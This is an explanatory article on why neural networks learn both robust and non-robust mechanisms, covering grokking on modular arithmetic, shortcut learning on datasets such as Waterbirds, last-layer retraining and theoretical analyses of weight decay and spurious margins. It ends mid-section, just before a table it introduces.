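# Robust and non-robust mechanisms in one neural network: why both are learned, and how training length and scale shift reliance between them

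## What does it mean for a network to have two mechanisms for one task?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. To train one, researchers feed it inputs whose correct answers they know, measure its error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, many thousands of times over. This procedure specifies what the network should answer on the training data, but not how it should compute those answers. Usually several different computations would fit the data, and a single trained network can contain more than one of them.

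These computations can differ in how well they hold up when conditions change. A network's answer may come from memorised training examples, from an incidental clue, or from the property that actually determines the correct answer, and on familiar inputs all three may give the same result. Two lines of research study these cases. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training data and only much later generalises, meaning that it also answers correctly on inputs it never trained on. In *shortcut learning*, a network gives right answers by relying on an incidental clue and fails once that clue is gone.

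### Mechanisms, features and logits

A *mechanism* is an internal computation that turns an input into an answer, and a *circuit* is the part of the network that carries it out. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a set of internal detectors and the weighted connections between them. They traced a car detector in an image classifier back to detectors for wheels and windows.

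Researchers don't use "mechanism" and "circuit" uniformly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside trained networks), treats the mechanism as whatever produces a behaviour and the circuit as a common way of describing it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), approaches also differ over what counts as a mechanism, from single neurons to paths through a network's changing internal state. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use "circuit" loosely for the mechanism itself, but consider only circuits that run from input to output. By that standard, a grass detector alone is not a mechanism for classifying cows, but it becomes part of one when connections carry its signal to the output.

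*Feature* has two senses that are easy to confuse. In interpretability, a feature is something inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions in the space of neuron activity, and parts of circuits as examples. In work on shortcuts, a feature is a property of the input. The *core feature* determines the correct label, while a *spurious feature* only tends to occur with that label in the training data. In a photograph of a cow, the cow is the core feature and the grass under it is a typical spurious one.

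For each possible answer the network produces a score, the *logit*, and the answer with the highest logit wins. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(o_y) / Σ exp(o_y′)

Here o_y is the logit for answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers y′. The usual *training loss*, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p(correct answer) over the training examples. With two possible answers, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If the correct answer's logit leads by 4, its probability is 98.2% and the loss is about 0.018, while a lead of 8 gives 99.97% and about 0.0003. So the loss keeps falling as the correct answer's logit lead grows, even after the network gets every training example right.

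*Weight decay* pulls the other way. It is a penalty on the size of the weights, and Varma and colleagues write the total as

L = L_cross-entropy + α · ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and α sets how heavily the penalty counts. Larger logits generally need larger weights, so training with weight decay ends in a balance between the two.

### Memorisation and grokking

A *robust mechanism* still gives right answers when the incidental regularities of the training data no longer hold, whereas a *non-robust mechanism* gives right answers only while they hold. Memorisation is the clearest example of a non-robust mechanism, and clock arithmetic illustrates it well. Five hours after eight is one o'clock, because the count starts again at twelve. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 positions, so 100 + 50 makes 150, which becomes 37.

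*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on this task. The training set was 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,830. A network can get all the training pairs right either by storing their answers or by computing the sum. Stored answers don't help on the remaining pairs, where a random guess is right one time in 113.

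The network first memorized the answers to its training pairs and later computed answers by addition. Its training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while its accuracy on pairs left out of training stayed low. Accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. By then, the network contained a circuit that does the addition by rotation around a circle.

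This delayed jump in test accuracy, long after training accuracy has become perfect, is called *grokking*. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described it in networks that learned tables of operations such as division modulo 97. The networks received each number as a symbol that didn't indicate its size or order. In the most striking run, with half the table used for training, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half hardly moved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to get close to perfect. The delay was typical when the training set was close to the smallest that let the network generalise within the allotted steps. With more data, the two accuracies tended to rise together.

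Grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in that million-step run, but Nanda and colleagues did not see it in their own setup without weight decay or a similar restraint on the weights. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand small models and found that grokking disappears when the model size, weight decay or amount of data is not right. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking beyond arithmetic, on images, language and molecules.

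### Shortcuts

The second main kind of non-robust mechanism is the *shortcut*, a simple rule built on a spurious feature. The standard example is a bird classifier that relies on the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset to study this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

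The bird is the core feature here, and the background is the spurious one. The *correlation strength*, λ, is the share of training examples on which the two agree. In Waterbirds, λ = 0.95. The other 5%, about 240 of the 4,795 training images, are *conflict examples*, on which a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background give different answers. Only 56 of them show a waterbird on land.

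Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these data. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training set. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination it handled worst, was 60.0%. Neither rule alone would produce that figure. A network using only the background would get essentially every conflict example wrong, and one using only the bird should do about equally well against either background. The network also classified every training image correctly, including the waterbirds on land, so it must have used something other than the background for those. We can't tell from these accuracies whether it used the bird or simply memorised the exceptions.

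*Shortcut learning* is the general name for this pattern. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location, and did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the objects. The paper also cites a more serious case, in which a network for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan. The hospital, combined with how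 common pneumonia was there, was enough to predict the disease reasonably well.

Memorisation and shortcuts therefore show up under different tests. An ordinary test set, drawn at random from the same source as the training data, exposes a network that has only memorised. Exposing a shortcut requires deliberately changing the conditions, because the spurious feature is just as helpful on an ordinary test set as it was in training.

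The two subjects do overlap. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) induced grokking on arithmetic-like tasks by adding input dimensions that carried spurious information.

### The output as a weighted sum

Suppose a network contains a robust circuit G and a non-robust circuit M, and each produces its own logits. The simplest way to combine them is to add:

o(x) = w_G·o_G(x) + w_M·o_M(x)

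Here x is the input, o_G(x) and o_M(x) are the logits that the two circuits produce separately, and the weights w_G and w_M set how strongly each circuit counts. A mechanism is *present* if its weight in this sum is not zero. The output *relies* on a mechanism if the answer depends on that mechanism's term.

The formula comes from a simulation that Varma and colleagues built to explain grokking. G and M were fixed lookup tables, and training adjusted only the strength of each. Both tables held the right answers for the training inputs, but on the test inputs G was right and M gave wrong answers with high confidence. In a real network, training has to produce the circuits as well as their strengths, the circuits may share neurons, and no single parameter corresponds to w_G.

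Still, the additive picture can be close to accurate. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took a network trained on Waterbirds and recorded its logits for each complete test image, for the bird alone on plain grey, and for the background alone. The sum of the logits for the two parts closely approximated the logits for the complete image. This supports the additive picture for one dataset, but it measures only the products w_G·o_G and w_M·o_M. Doubling a weight and halving the circuit's output would leave the product unchanged, so the weights are meaningful only once the scale of the circuits' outputs is fixed.

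The table below applies the formula to two imaginary bird classifiers, using invented numbers. Each number in the table is the logit for "waterbird" minus the logit for "landbird", so a positive number means the network predicts "waterbird". Network A has w_G = 3 and w_M = 1, and network B has w_G = 1 and w_M = 3.

| Image | Bird rule, o_G | Background rule, o_M | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
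| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | +4, waterbird | +4, waterbird |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −4, landbird | −4, landbird |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | +2, waterbird | −2, landbird |

Both networks contain both mechanisms. On the first two images, A and B produce numerically identical outputs, and testing more images of that kind would not distinguish them. Deleting either mechanism from either network would not change its answers on those images, because the other mechanism would give the same answer. The waterbird on land is a conflict example, and the networks answer it differently because A relies on the bird and B on the background.

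A conflict example gives evidence about which mechanism a network relies on, but it can leave open whether the other mechanism is present. For example, a network C with w_G = 4 and w_M = 0 contains no background rule, yet it gives the same three answers as A. The outputs differ only in strength on the last image, where C gives +4 and A gives +2, so someone who records only the answers will miss the difference.

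A small internal change can also have a large visible effect. The output on the conflict image is w_G − w_M. If the weights move from 1.9 and 2.1 to 2.1 and 1.9, the answer on that image flips, even though both mechanisms keep almost their old strength and the first two rows stay at +4 and −4. With real photographs, the size of each term varies from one image to the next, so the answers need not all flip at once. The bird may determine the answer on some conflict images and the background on others, which is one way to get a figure like 60.0%.

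### Robust to what?

Calling a mechanism robust means little without saying which change in conditions it is robust to. The circuit that adds modulo 113 works on new pairs of numbers but is useless if the task becomes addition modulo 97. Similarly, a classifier that handles unusual backgrounds may still misclassify unusual birds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) compared training methods on a version of Waterbirds with a shifted mix of species in the minority group, and found that most of the existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

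Whether a mechanism is robust depends on the task as much as on the conditions. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks to classify the background in Waterbirds images, which made the bird the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% at λ = 0.95, compared with 93.2% after training on balanced data. Relying on the bird is therefore a shortcut in this task, although it is the robust mechanism for classifying birds. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge the general point, writing that which rule counts as the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

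"Robust" has a narrower sense in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly, often invisibly to a person, to change a network's answer. There, a network is robust if no alteration below a certain size changes its answers. Such a network can still rely on an image's background, because swapping a forest for an ocean is a larger alteration than that.

A robust mechanism can also be undesirable. For example, a firm might train a network on its past hiring decisions, which were made by people who favoured men. The label is the decision, and an applicant's sex helped determine it, so sex is a core feature by the definition above. A mechanism that reproduces this prejudice is fully robust because it will still predict the firm's decisions correctly when the applicants, vacancies and CV layouts change, but it will also keep discriminating against women.

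## What is the evidence that networks learn both?

The Waterbirds accuracies above don't show whether the network had learned to recognise birds or had only memorised the training images with unusual backgrounds. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land (λ = 1), so it had no images with unusual backgrounds to memorise.

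This network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94.0% on images of the same birds against plain grey. A network trained with balanced backgrounds scored 94.7% on the grey images, so the first network could classify birds almost as well, even though it could have fit its training data using the background alone.

This result shows that the network contained the whole bird mechanism, from input to output, and not just a bird detector, because its own final layer produced the right answer from the bird. In the worst group of ordinary images, the background outweighed this mechanism most of the time.

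### Retraining the last layer

Researchers can't always delete the spurious feature from an image, and when they can, the results can be misleading. For example, if the spurious feature is a handwritten 0 or 1, the network may process a blank space like a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

*Last-layer retraining* leaves the images alone and changes the network instead. A classifier's final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the numbers that the earlier layers produce. Refitting only those weights shows what information the earlier layers already supply. Kirichenko and colleagues did this as follows:

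1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the full training set, with its spurious correlation.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the others. In ResNet-50, the image network they used for Waterbirds, the frozen layers turn each image into 2,048 numbers.
3. Build a small balanced dataset from images held out of training. Keep every example in the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
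4. Fit a new final layer to the balanced data by logistic regression, which looks for the weighted sum that best separates the classes. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful numbers to zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

They applied this to Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to classify whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. The spurious feature is gender, and blond men make up 1% of the images. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The spurious features are words such as "never", which are more common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. They used BERT, an early transformer language model, for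 the two text datasets.

The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after retraining. For the last two columns, the earlier layers were trained without the minority groups (in Waterbirds, the conflict examples), which were used only to refit the final layer.

| Dataset | Before | After | Before, no minority groups | After, no minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 31.9% | 89.9% |
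| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 8.4% | 66.5% |

Worst-group accuracy rose in every case. In the networks trained on all groups, average accuracy, weighted as before, fell by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points because the spurious feature helps on typical examples.

Learning the task from scratch on the balanced data can't account for the whole result, particularly on Waterbirds. When the researchers trained all the layers on that data alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they refitted only the final layer. On CelebA the gap was smaller, at 77.8% against 88.3%.

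Kirichenko and colleagues trained Waterbirds networks under eight combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and weight decay. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The settings strongly affected how much the output relied on the bird, but had little effect on how much information about the bird the network contained.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found the same pattern when they compared training methods. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss, reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 68.8% for standard training. After last-layer retraining, Group DRO reached 90.0% and standard training 91.1%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays,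 no specialised method beat standard training by more than 1–2 points after retraining. These methods had mainly improved how the network weights features that standard training also learns.

Izmailov and colleagues also refitted the final layer to predict the background, the spurious feature, instead of the bird, and got a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. The earlier layers of one network therefore held enough information to predict either the bird or the background well.

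### What comes from pretraining

One weakness of the Waterbirds evidence is that the networks started with weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rather than random ones. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted just a new final layer, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% on Waterbirds. Training the earlier layers on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9%. For a larger network, whose pretraining labels included many of the same bird species, accuracy was 94.0% without this training and 94.3% with it.

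The network therefore had most of the bird information before it was trained on Waterbirds. The experiments show that training on biased data leaves this information largely intact, but they provide much less evidence about whether such training would create it. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning.

Starting from random weights is a more direct test because the network can't get the core feature from pretraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to 53.9%. Waterbirds is a small dataset, and the network had learned little about birds from it. On CelebA, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%, close to the 88.3% they obtained with pretraining. CelebA is therefore better evidence that a network can learn the core feature from the biased data itself.

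### Networks that score 0%

The most extreme cases come from *Dominoes*, a set of images that each stack one smaller picture on top of another. In Kirichenko and colleagues' version, the top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1. These digits are easy to tell apart and serve as the spurious feature. The bottom half shows the core feature, which has three versions: the digits 7 and 9, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. The networks started from random weights, so they could not have learned these features in pretraining.

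When the two halves agreed in every training image (λ = 1), the networks scored 0% in the worst group, where the halves conflict, because they followed the top half every time. But after the researchers refitted the final layer on balanced data, the network trained with 7s and 9s got 99% of the worst group right.

A network that has learned to read 0s and 1s has detectors for lines and curves that could also help it classify 7s and 9s, so the 99% needs a comparison. The researchers trained other networks on the top halves only, then refitted their final layers to classify the bottom halves. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothing and 61.4% for the vehicles. For the digits, training on the complete images cut the error from 7.5% to about 1%, so the network had learned something specific about 7s and 9s. For clothing and vehicles, training on the complete images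 gave no clear advantage at λ = 1. When 1% or 5% of the training images were conflict examples, it gave an advantage in all three versions.

A second dataset, ColorMNIST, gave similar results. It groups the ten digits into five pairs and links each pair to a colour. At λ = 1, worst-group accuracy was 0% before retraining and 77.3% after, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation. General-purpose detectors may again explain part of the 77.3%.

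In these cases the network contained the core feature, but its output did not rely on that feature when the two features conflicted. It is less certain than in Waterbirds that the network had a complete core mechanism. In Waterbirds, the original final layer could classify birds on a grey background, but in these cases the retraining may have created the connection between the core feature and the output.

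### Two subnetworks

Retraining shows what information the earlier layers hold, but not how the computation is split among their neurons. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this in *Complexity Matters*, using artificial data simple enough for them to follow individual neurons. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. Some entries determine the core feature, others determine the spurious feature, and the rest are irrelevant.

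In one task, both features are *parities*, meaning products of input entries. The spurious feature is the product of 4 entries and the core feature is the product of 10. Flipping the sign of any one of the 10 entries flips the sign of the product, so knowing only nine of them doesn't help predict it. This makes long parities very hard to learn.

The other task uses *staircase functions*. A staircase of degree 3 computes x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and outputs +1 if the total is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. It is easier than a parity of the same degree because a network can learn it one term at a time. In this task, the spurious feature had degree 7 and the core feature had degree 14. λ was 0.9 in both tasks.

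The network had two layers and 100 neurons. The researchers supplied fresh examples throughout training, so the network could not rely on memorisation. In the parity task, it first learned the spurious rule and used it to answer, then later switched to the core rule. In the staircase task, it learned parts of both rules at the same time.

In both tasks the neurons separated into two groups. Spurious neurons gained large weights on the spurious entries early in training, and almost all of them kept those weights. Core neurons came from the rest and gradually built up weights on the core entries. The network thus added a second circuit rather than converting the first. Qiu and colleagues also found this separation in a four-layer network.

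Whether the spurious subnetwork lasted depended on λ. At high values such as 0.9, its weights stayed large long after the network had learned the core rule, even with a penalty on the weights. The researchers attribute this to the spurious rule still slightly lowering the training loss. At λ of about 0.6, the spurious subnetwork shrank as the network learned the core rule, and its feature became harder to decode. When the correlation is weak, a network can therefore learn both mechanisms and later lose most of the spurious one.

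In the same networks, retraining the last layer on balanced data reduced the mean final-layer weight of spurious neurons almost to zero, from 0.97 to 0.01 in the parity task and from 0.77 to 0.01 in the staircase task. The mean weight of core neurons fell by a smaller proportion, from 1.53 to 0.57 in the parity task and from 1.38 to 0.17 in the staircase task. Retraining did not change the earlier layer, so it removed the network's reliance on the spurious neurons without removing the feature.

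It is less clear that image networks separate in this way. Qiu and colleagues refitted the final layer of a Waterbirds network twice, once for the bird and once for the background. The bird version gave significant weight to 135 neurons and the background version to 72, with only 6 in common. In CelebA, the numbers were 149 and 134, with 12 in common. The small overlaps show that the two features can be read from mostly different neurons, which the researchers take as evidence of two subnetworks. But random selections of the same sizes from 2,048 neurons would share about 5 neurons for Waterbirds and about 10 for CelebA, so we would expect similar overlaps by chance if each refit simply used few neurons.

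### Learning from patterns people can't see

Networks can also learn predictive patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object.

Researchers started with an ordinary trained network. For each training image, they chose a wrong class and calculated a tiny alteration that made the network predict that class. They then relabelled the altered image with the wrong class. An altered photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

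When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. Almost every training label looked wrong to a person, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also help to identify objects in ordinary photographs.

In a stricter version, every class received one fixed wrong label. All dogs, for example, were labeled as frogs. The visible object now predicted the training label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would get the ordinary test images wrong. Each test image was in effect a conflict example, because the visible object and the subtle patterns indicated different answers. The new network still got 43.7% right, so the subtle patterns often determined its answer.

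These patterns continue to predict the right label on ordinary test images, so they aren't spurious features in the sense used above. They are non-robust in the narrower, adversarial sense, because a tiny alteration can reverse them. The original network must have responded to them, since the alterations changed its answers. The experiment therefore shows that a network can use predictive patterns besides the visible ones, but it doesn't show that the two kinds belong to separate circuits.

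### When the core feature is missing or mixed in

Networks don't always learn both features. The clearest exceptions occur when the spurious correlation is perfect and the core feature is much harder to learn. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on Dominoes images at λ = 1 relied entirely on the simple half. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this, but noted that the earlier study measured accuracy only on the complete images, which shows which feature a network relies on but not whether it has also learned the other. Their own results with cars and trucks suggest that the networks had largely failed to learn the core feature. They also cite Hermann and Lampinen (2020), who looked inside networks trained on other artificial data and found that some predictive features were not represented.

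Even with an imperfect correlation, the network needs enough data to learn the harder feature. Qiu and colleagues found that networks trained on unlimited fresh data eventually learned the core parity perfectly, even at λ = 0.99, but many runs with a fixed training set never learned it well. They also built a harder Dominoes task with cats versus dogs as the core feature, cars versus trucks as the spurious one, and λ = 0.95. Last-layer retraining gave about 78% accuracy on balanced test images, compared with 85% for a network trained without the correlation, so the network had learned the core feature, but less well.

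How well a network learns the core feature also depends on how noisy that feature is. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) argues that standard training learns the core feature well only if that feature predicts the training labels more reliably than the spurious feature does. The usual Waterbirds data meets this condition, because the bird always matches the label and the background fails to match it 5% of the time. In other datasets, labelling errors could make the core feature less reliable than the spurious one.

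They analysed a simple two-layer linear network that predicts a number from both features. The lowest training loss gives the core feature this share of the weight:

share = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

Here η_core and η_spu are the sizes of the random errors in the core and spurious features. The core feature's share is 80% if it has half as much error as the spurious feature, and 20% if it has twice as much. Last-layer retraining may not correct a low core share, because a single neuron can mix the two features. Increasing the weight on that neuron to strengthen the core feature also amplifies the noise from the spurious one.

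To test this on images, Ye and colleagues gave some Waterbirds images the wrong label while keeping the background's error rate at 5%. After last-layer retraining, they compared the worst-group accuracy of networks trained on Waterbirds with that of the same pretrained network without that training. With no wrong labels, training on Waterbirds improved accuracy by 1.8 points. With 10% wrong labels, it reduced accuracy by 5.5 points. On their Dominoes images, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12.

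Noise therefore weakened the core feature, and training sometimes left it worse than pretraining had. But the noise didn't erase the feature. With 10% wrong labels on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after retraining was still 87.6%. Ye and colleagues defined the groups by background alone, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Sometimes the two features are hard to separate even in principle. In MultiNLI, "never" is a spurious clue, but it is also part of the sentence's meaning, and removing it can change the correct answer. Qiu and colleagues therefore question whether such datasets can be described as having two separate features. This overlap may help explain why retraining improved worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by only about nine points. It also limits what we can conclude from the BERT results about two distinct mechanisms in language models.

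A medical example shows that the features can remain mixed after retraining. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) trained networks to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. To create a balanced set for retraining, they pasted patches onto some malignant images.

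Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.4% to 85.8% but lowered it on benign lesions without patches from 94.3% to 77.7%. Le and colleagues also mapped the image areas to which individual neurons responded. Some neurons responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch. A third group responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when one was present. Retraining set 96% of the final-layer weights to zero but kept some of these mixed neurons. Le and colleagues conclude that the retrained networks were still susceptible to the spurious feature, though they caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

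Retraining may also have added a new shortcut. Afterwards, the networks recognised 98.6% of malignant lesions with patches, compared with 85.8% of those without. If the networks had ignored the patches, the two figures should have been similar, as they were before retraining (65.0% and 64.4%). One possible explanation is that every patch on a malignant image was pasted, in both the retraining and test sets, while the patches on benign images were real. The new final layer could therefore have learned to treat a pasted patch as a sign of cancer.

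## Why does training not remove the weaker mechanism?

Training removes a mechanism only if the loss is lower without it, and the loss does not measure whether a mechanism would still work under different conditions. A non-robust mechanism can therefore stay in a network because it still lowers the loss a little, or because it raises the loss so slightly that training takes a very long time to remove it.

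A memorising circuit gives the right answer on every training example, so the cross-entropy loss creates no pressure to replace it with a generalising circuit. Any such pressure has to come from something like weight decay. But a shortcut gives wrong answers on the conflict examples, which increases the cross-entropy loss and so creates pressure to replace the shortcut.

### Dividing the weight between two circuits

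Varma and colleagues studied memorisation with a theorem about circuits that give identical logits on the training data. As in their simulation, the output is the sum of the circuits' logits, each multiplied by a strength w_i, and training adjusts only these strengths. P_i is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) that circuit i needs when its strength is 1. A circuit with a lower P_i is more efficient, because it produces the same logits from smaller weights.

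The theorem also needs a rule for how the norm grows as a circuit gets stronger. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer network makes the output eight times as large. So making a circuit w times as strong requires weights that are only w^(1/κ) times as large, and its norm becomes w^(1/κ)·P. The loss to minimise is then

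L = L_train(Σ w_i) + (α/q) · Σ (w_i^(1/κ) · P_i)^q

Ordinary weight decay has q = 2. The circuits give the same training logits, so L_train depends only on their total strength. Moving strength from one circuit to another changes only the penalty, and the problem is to divide a given total as cheaply as possible. The answer depends on κ:

- If κ is at least q, each extra unit of strength costs no more than the one before. The cheapest choice is to put everything into the most efficient circuit, and the others get zero.
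- If κ is smaller than q, each extra unit costs more than the one before, and the first small amount costs almost nothing. The cheapest choice gives every circuit some strength.

When κ is smaller than q, the penalty is lowest when a little extra strength would cost the same in every circuit. This happens when P_i^q · w_i^((q−κ)/κ) is equal for all of them, which gives

w_i ∝ P_i^(−qκ/(q−κ))

In the simulation, q = 2 and κ = 1.2, and the costs are 1 for the generalising circuit and 2 for the memorising circuit. The exponent is −(2 × 1.2)/0.8 = −3, so the memorising circuit is 2⁻³, or one eighth, as strong as the generalising circuit. The table shows the penalty for several ways of dividing a total strength of 9. These figures were calculated from the simulation's settings and are not results from the paper.

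| Generalising circuit | Memorising circuit | Penalty, in units of α/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 |
| 7 | 2 | 38.3 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 |
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 |

Keeping the memorising circuit at one eighth strength makes the penalty about 8% lower than removing it completely. On a new input, the generalising circuit gives the right answer a logit of 8, the memorising circuit gives a wrong answer a logit of 1, and the other 111 possible answers get 0. Test accuracy is therefore still 100%, and the memorising circuit changes only the network's confidence. The right answer has a probability of 96.3% on test inputs and 98.6% on training inputs.

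The division between the two circuits doesn't depend on the weight decay coefficient α, so stronger weight decay would weaken both circuits but leave the ratio at eight to one. Longer training wouldn't remove the memorising circuit either, because the loss is lowest at this ratio.

### The puzzle about depth

This explanation has a difficulty. If κ is the number of layers, any network with at least two layers has κ ≥ 2, and the theorem predicts that only the most efficient circuit survives under ordinary weight decay. The simulation's value of 1.2 is not a possible number of layers.

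The experiments nevertheless suggest that networks use a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition with different amounts of data and estimated how much each circuit contributed to the logit of the correct answer. The ratio of the two contributions changed smoothly with the amount of data, over six orders of magnitude, as the theorem predicts for κ below 2. Some networks also settled at a middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They say their theory does not determine which case will occur in practice.

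One possible explanation is that in a transformer, κ doesn't equal the number of layers. The scaling rule comes from a simple network in which each layer feeds only the next, but a transformer also has attention and connections that bypass layers. Still, even a one-layer transformer multiplies its signal by several sets of weights in turn, so it isn't obvious why its effective κ would be below 2.

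Unfinished training could also account for some of the mixtures. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the partly generalising networks would have generalised fully with more training. However, they also found middling accuracy when they trained networks that had already generalised to convergence on less data. If κ were above 2, an unequal mixture shouldn't be stable, because shifting strength towards one of the circuits would lower the penalty.

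The exact ratios between the two circuits' logits are also unreliable. Varma and colleagues knew what form the addition circuit's logits take, so they attributed the part of the output with that form to the generalising circuit and the rest to memorisation. They warn that this tends to overestimate the generalising circuit and underestimate the memorising one. Test accuracy doesn't depend on separating the logits, so this error can't explain why it is middling.

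The most convincing explanation is that a real circuit's logits vary across training inputs. If each circuit were equally strong on all inputs, as in the simulation, the stronger one would determine every test answer, and accuracy would be close to either 100% or zero. One of their networks instead stayed at about 55% for ten million passes through the training data, so the balance between the circuits must have varied from one input to another. Varma and colleagues suggest something similar for networks retrained on less data, where the generalising circuit may be stronger on gradually more inputs as the dataset grows.

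When circuits differ in this way, one can contribute most where the other is weak, so a mixture can lower the training loss for any value of κ. The theorem doesn't cover this case or circuits that share parts. It shows that weight decay can leave a less efficient circuit in place, but it doesn't show that this is why real networks contain mixtures.

### How strong should a shortcut be?

Qiu and colleagues analysed shortcut learning in a network that chooses between two answers and has formed separate core and spurious subnetworks. The *core margin*, γc, is the logit lead that the core subnetwork gives the correct answer. The *spurious margin*, γs, is the logit lead that the spurious subnetwork gives the answer indicated by the spurious feature. When the core and spurious features indicate the same answer, the correct answer leads by γc + γs. On conflict examples, it leads by γc − γs, so the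 network answers wrongly if γs is larger than γc.

The function φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a lead into a probability. The features agree on a share λ of the training examples, so the average loss is

L = −λ log φ(γc + γs) − (1 − λ) log φ(γc − γs)

To find the best spurious margin for a given core margin, set the slope of the loss with respect to γs to zero:

λ · [1 − φ(γc + γs)] = (1 − λ) · [1 − φ(γc − γs)]

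Each bracket is 1 minus the probability of the correct answer. The left side is the pressure from ordinary examples to strengthen the shortcut, and the right side is the pressure from conflict examples to weaken it.

Before the network has learned the core feature, γc = 0, and the solution is γs = log(λ/(1 − λ)). At λ = 0.9 this is log 9, or about 2.2, which makes the network 90% confident in the answer that the spurious feature indicates. That is the right confidence for a predictor that uses only this feature.

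Once the core margin is large, 1 − φ(x) is approximately e^(−x). The condition becomes λ·e^(−γc−γs) = (1 − λ)·e^(−γc+γs). The core margin cancels, leaving

γs = ½ · log(λ/(1 − λ))

The best spurious margin therefore falls by only half, to about 1.1 at λ = 0.9. The table shows the values in between, calculated from the same condition.

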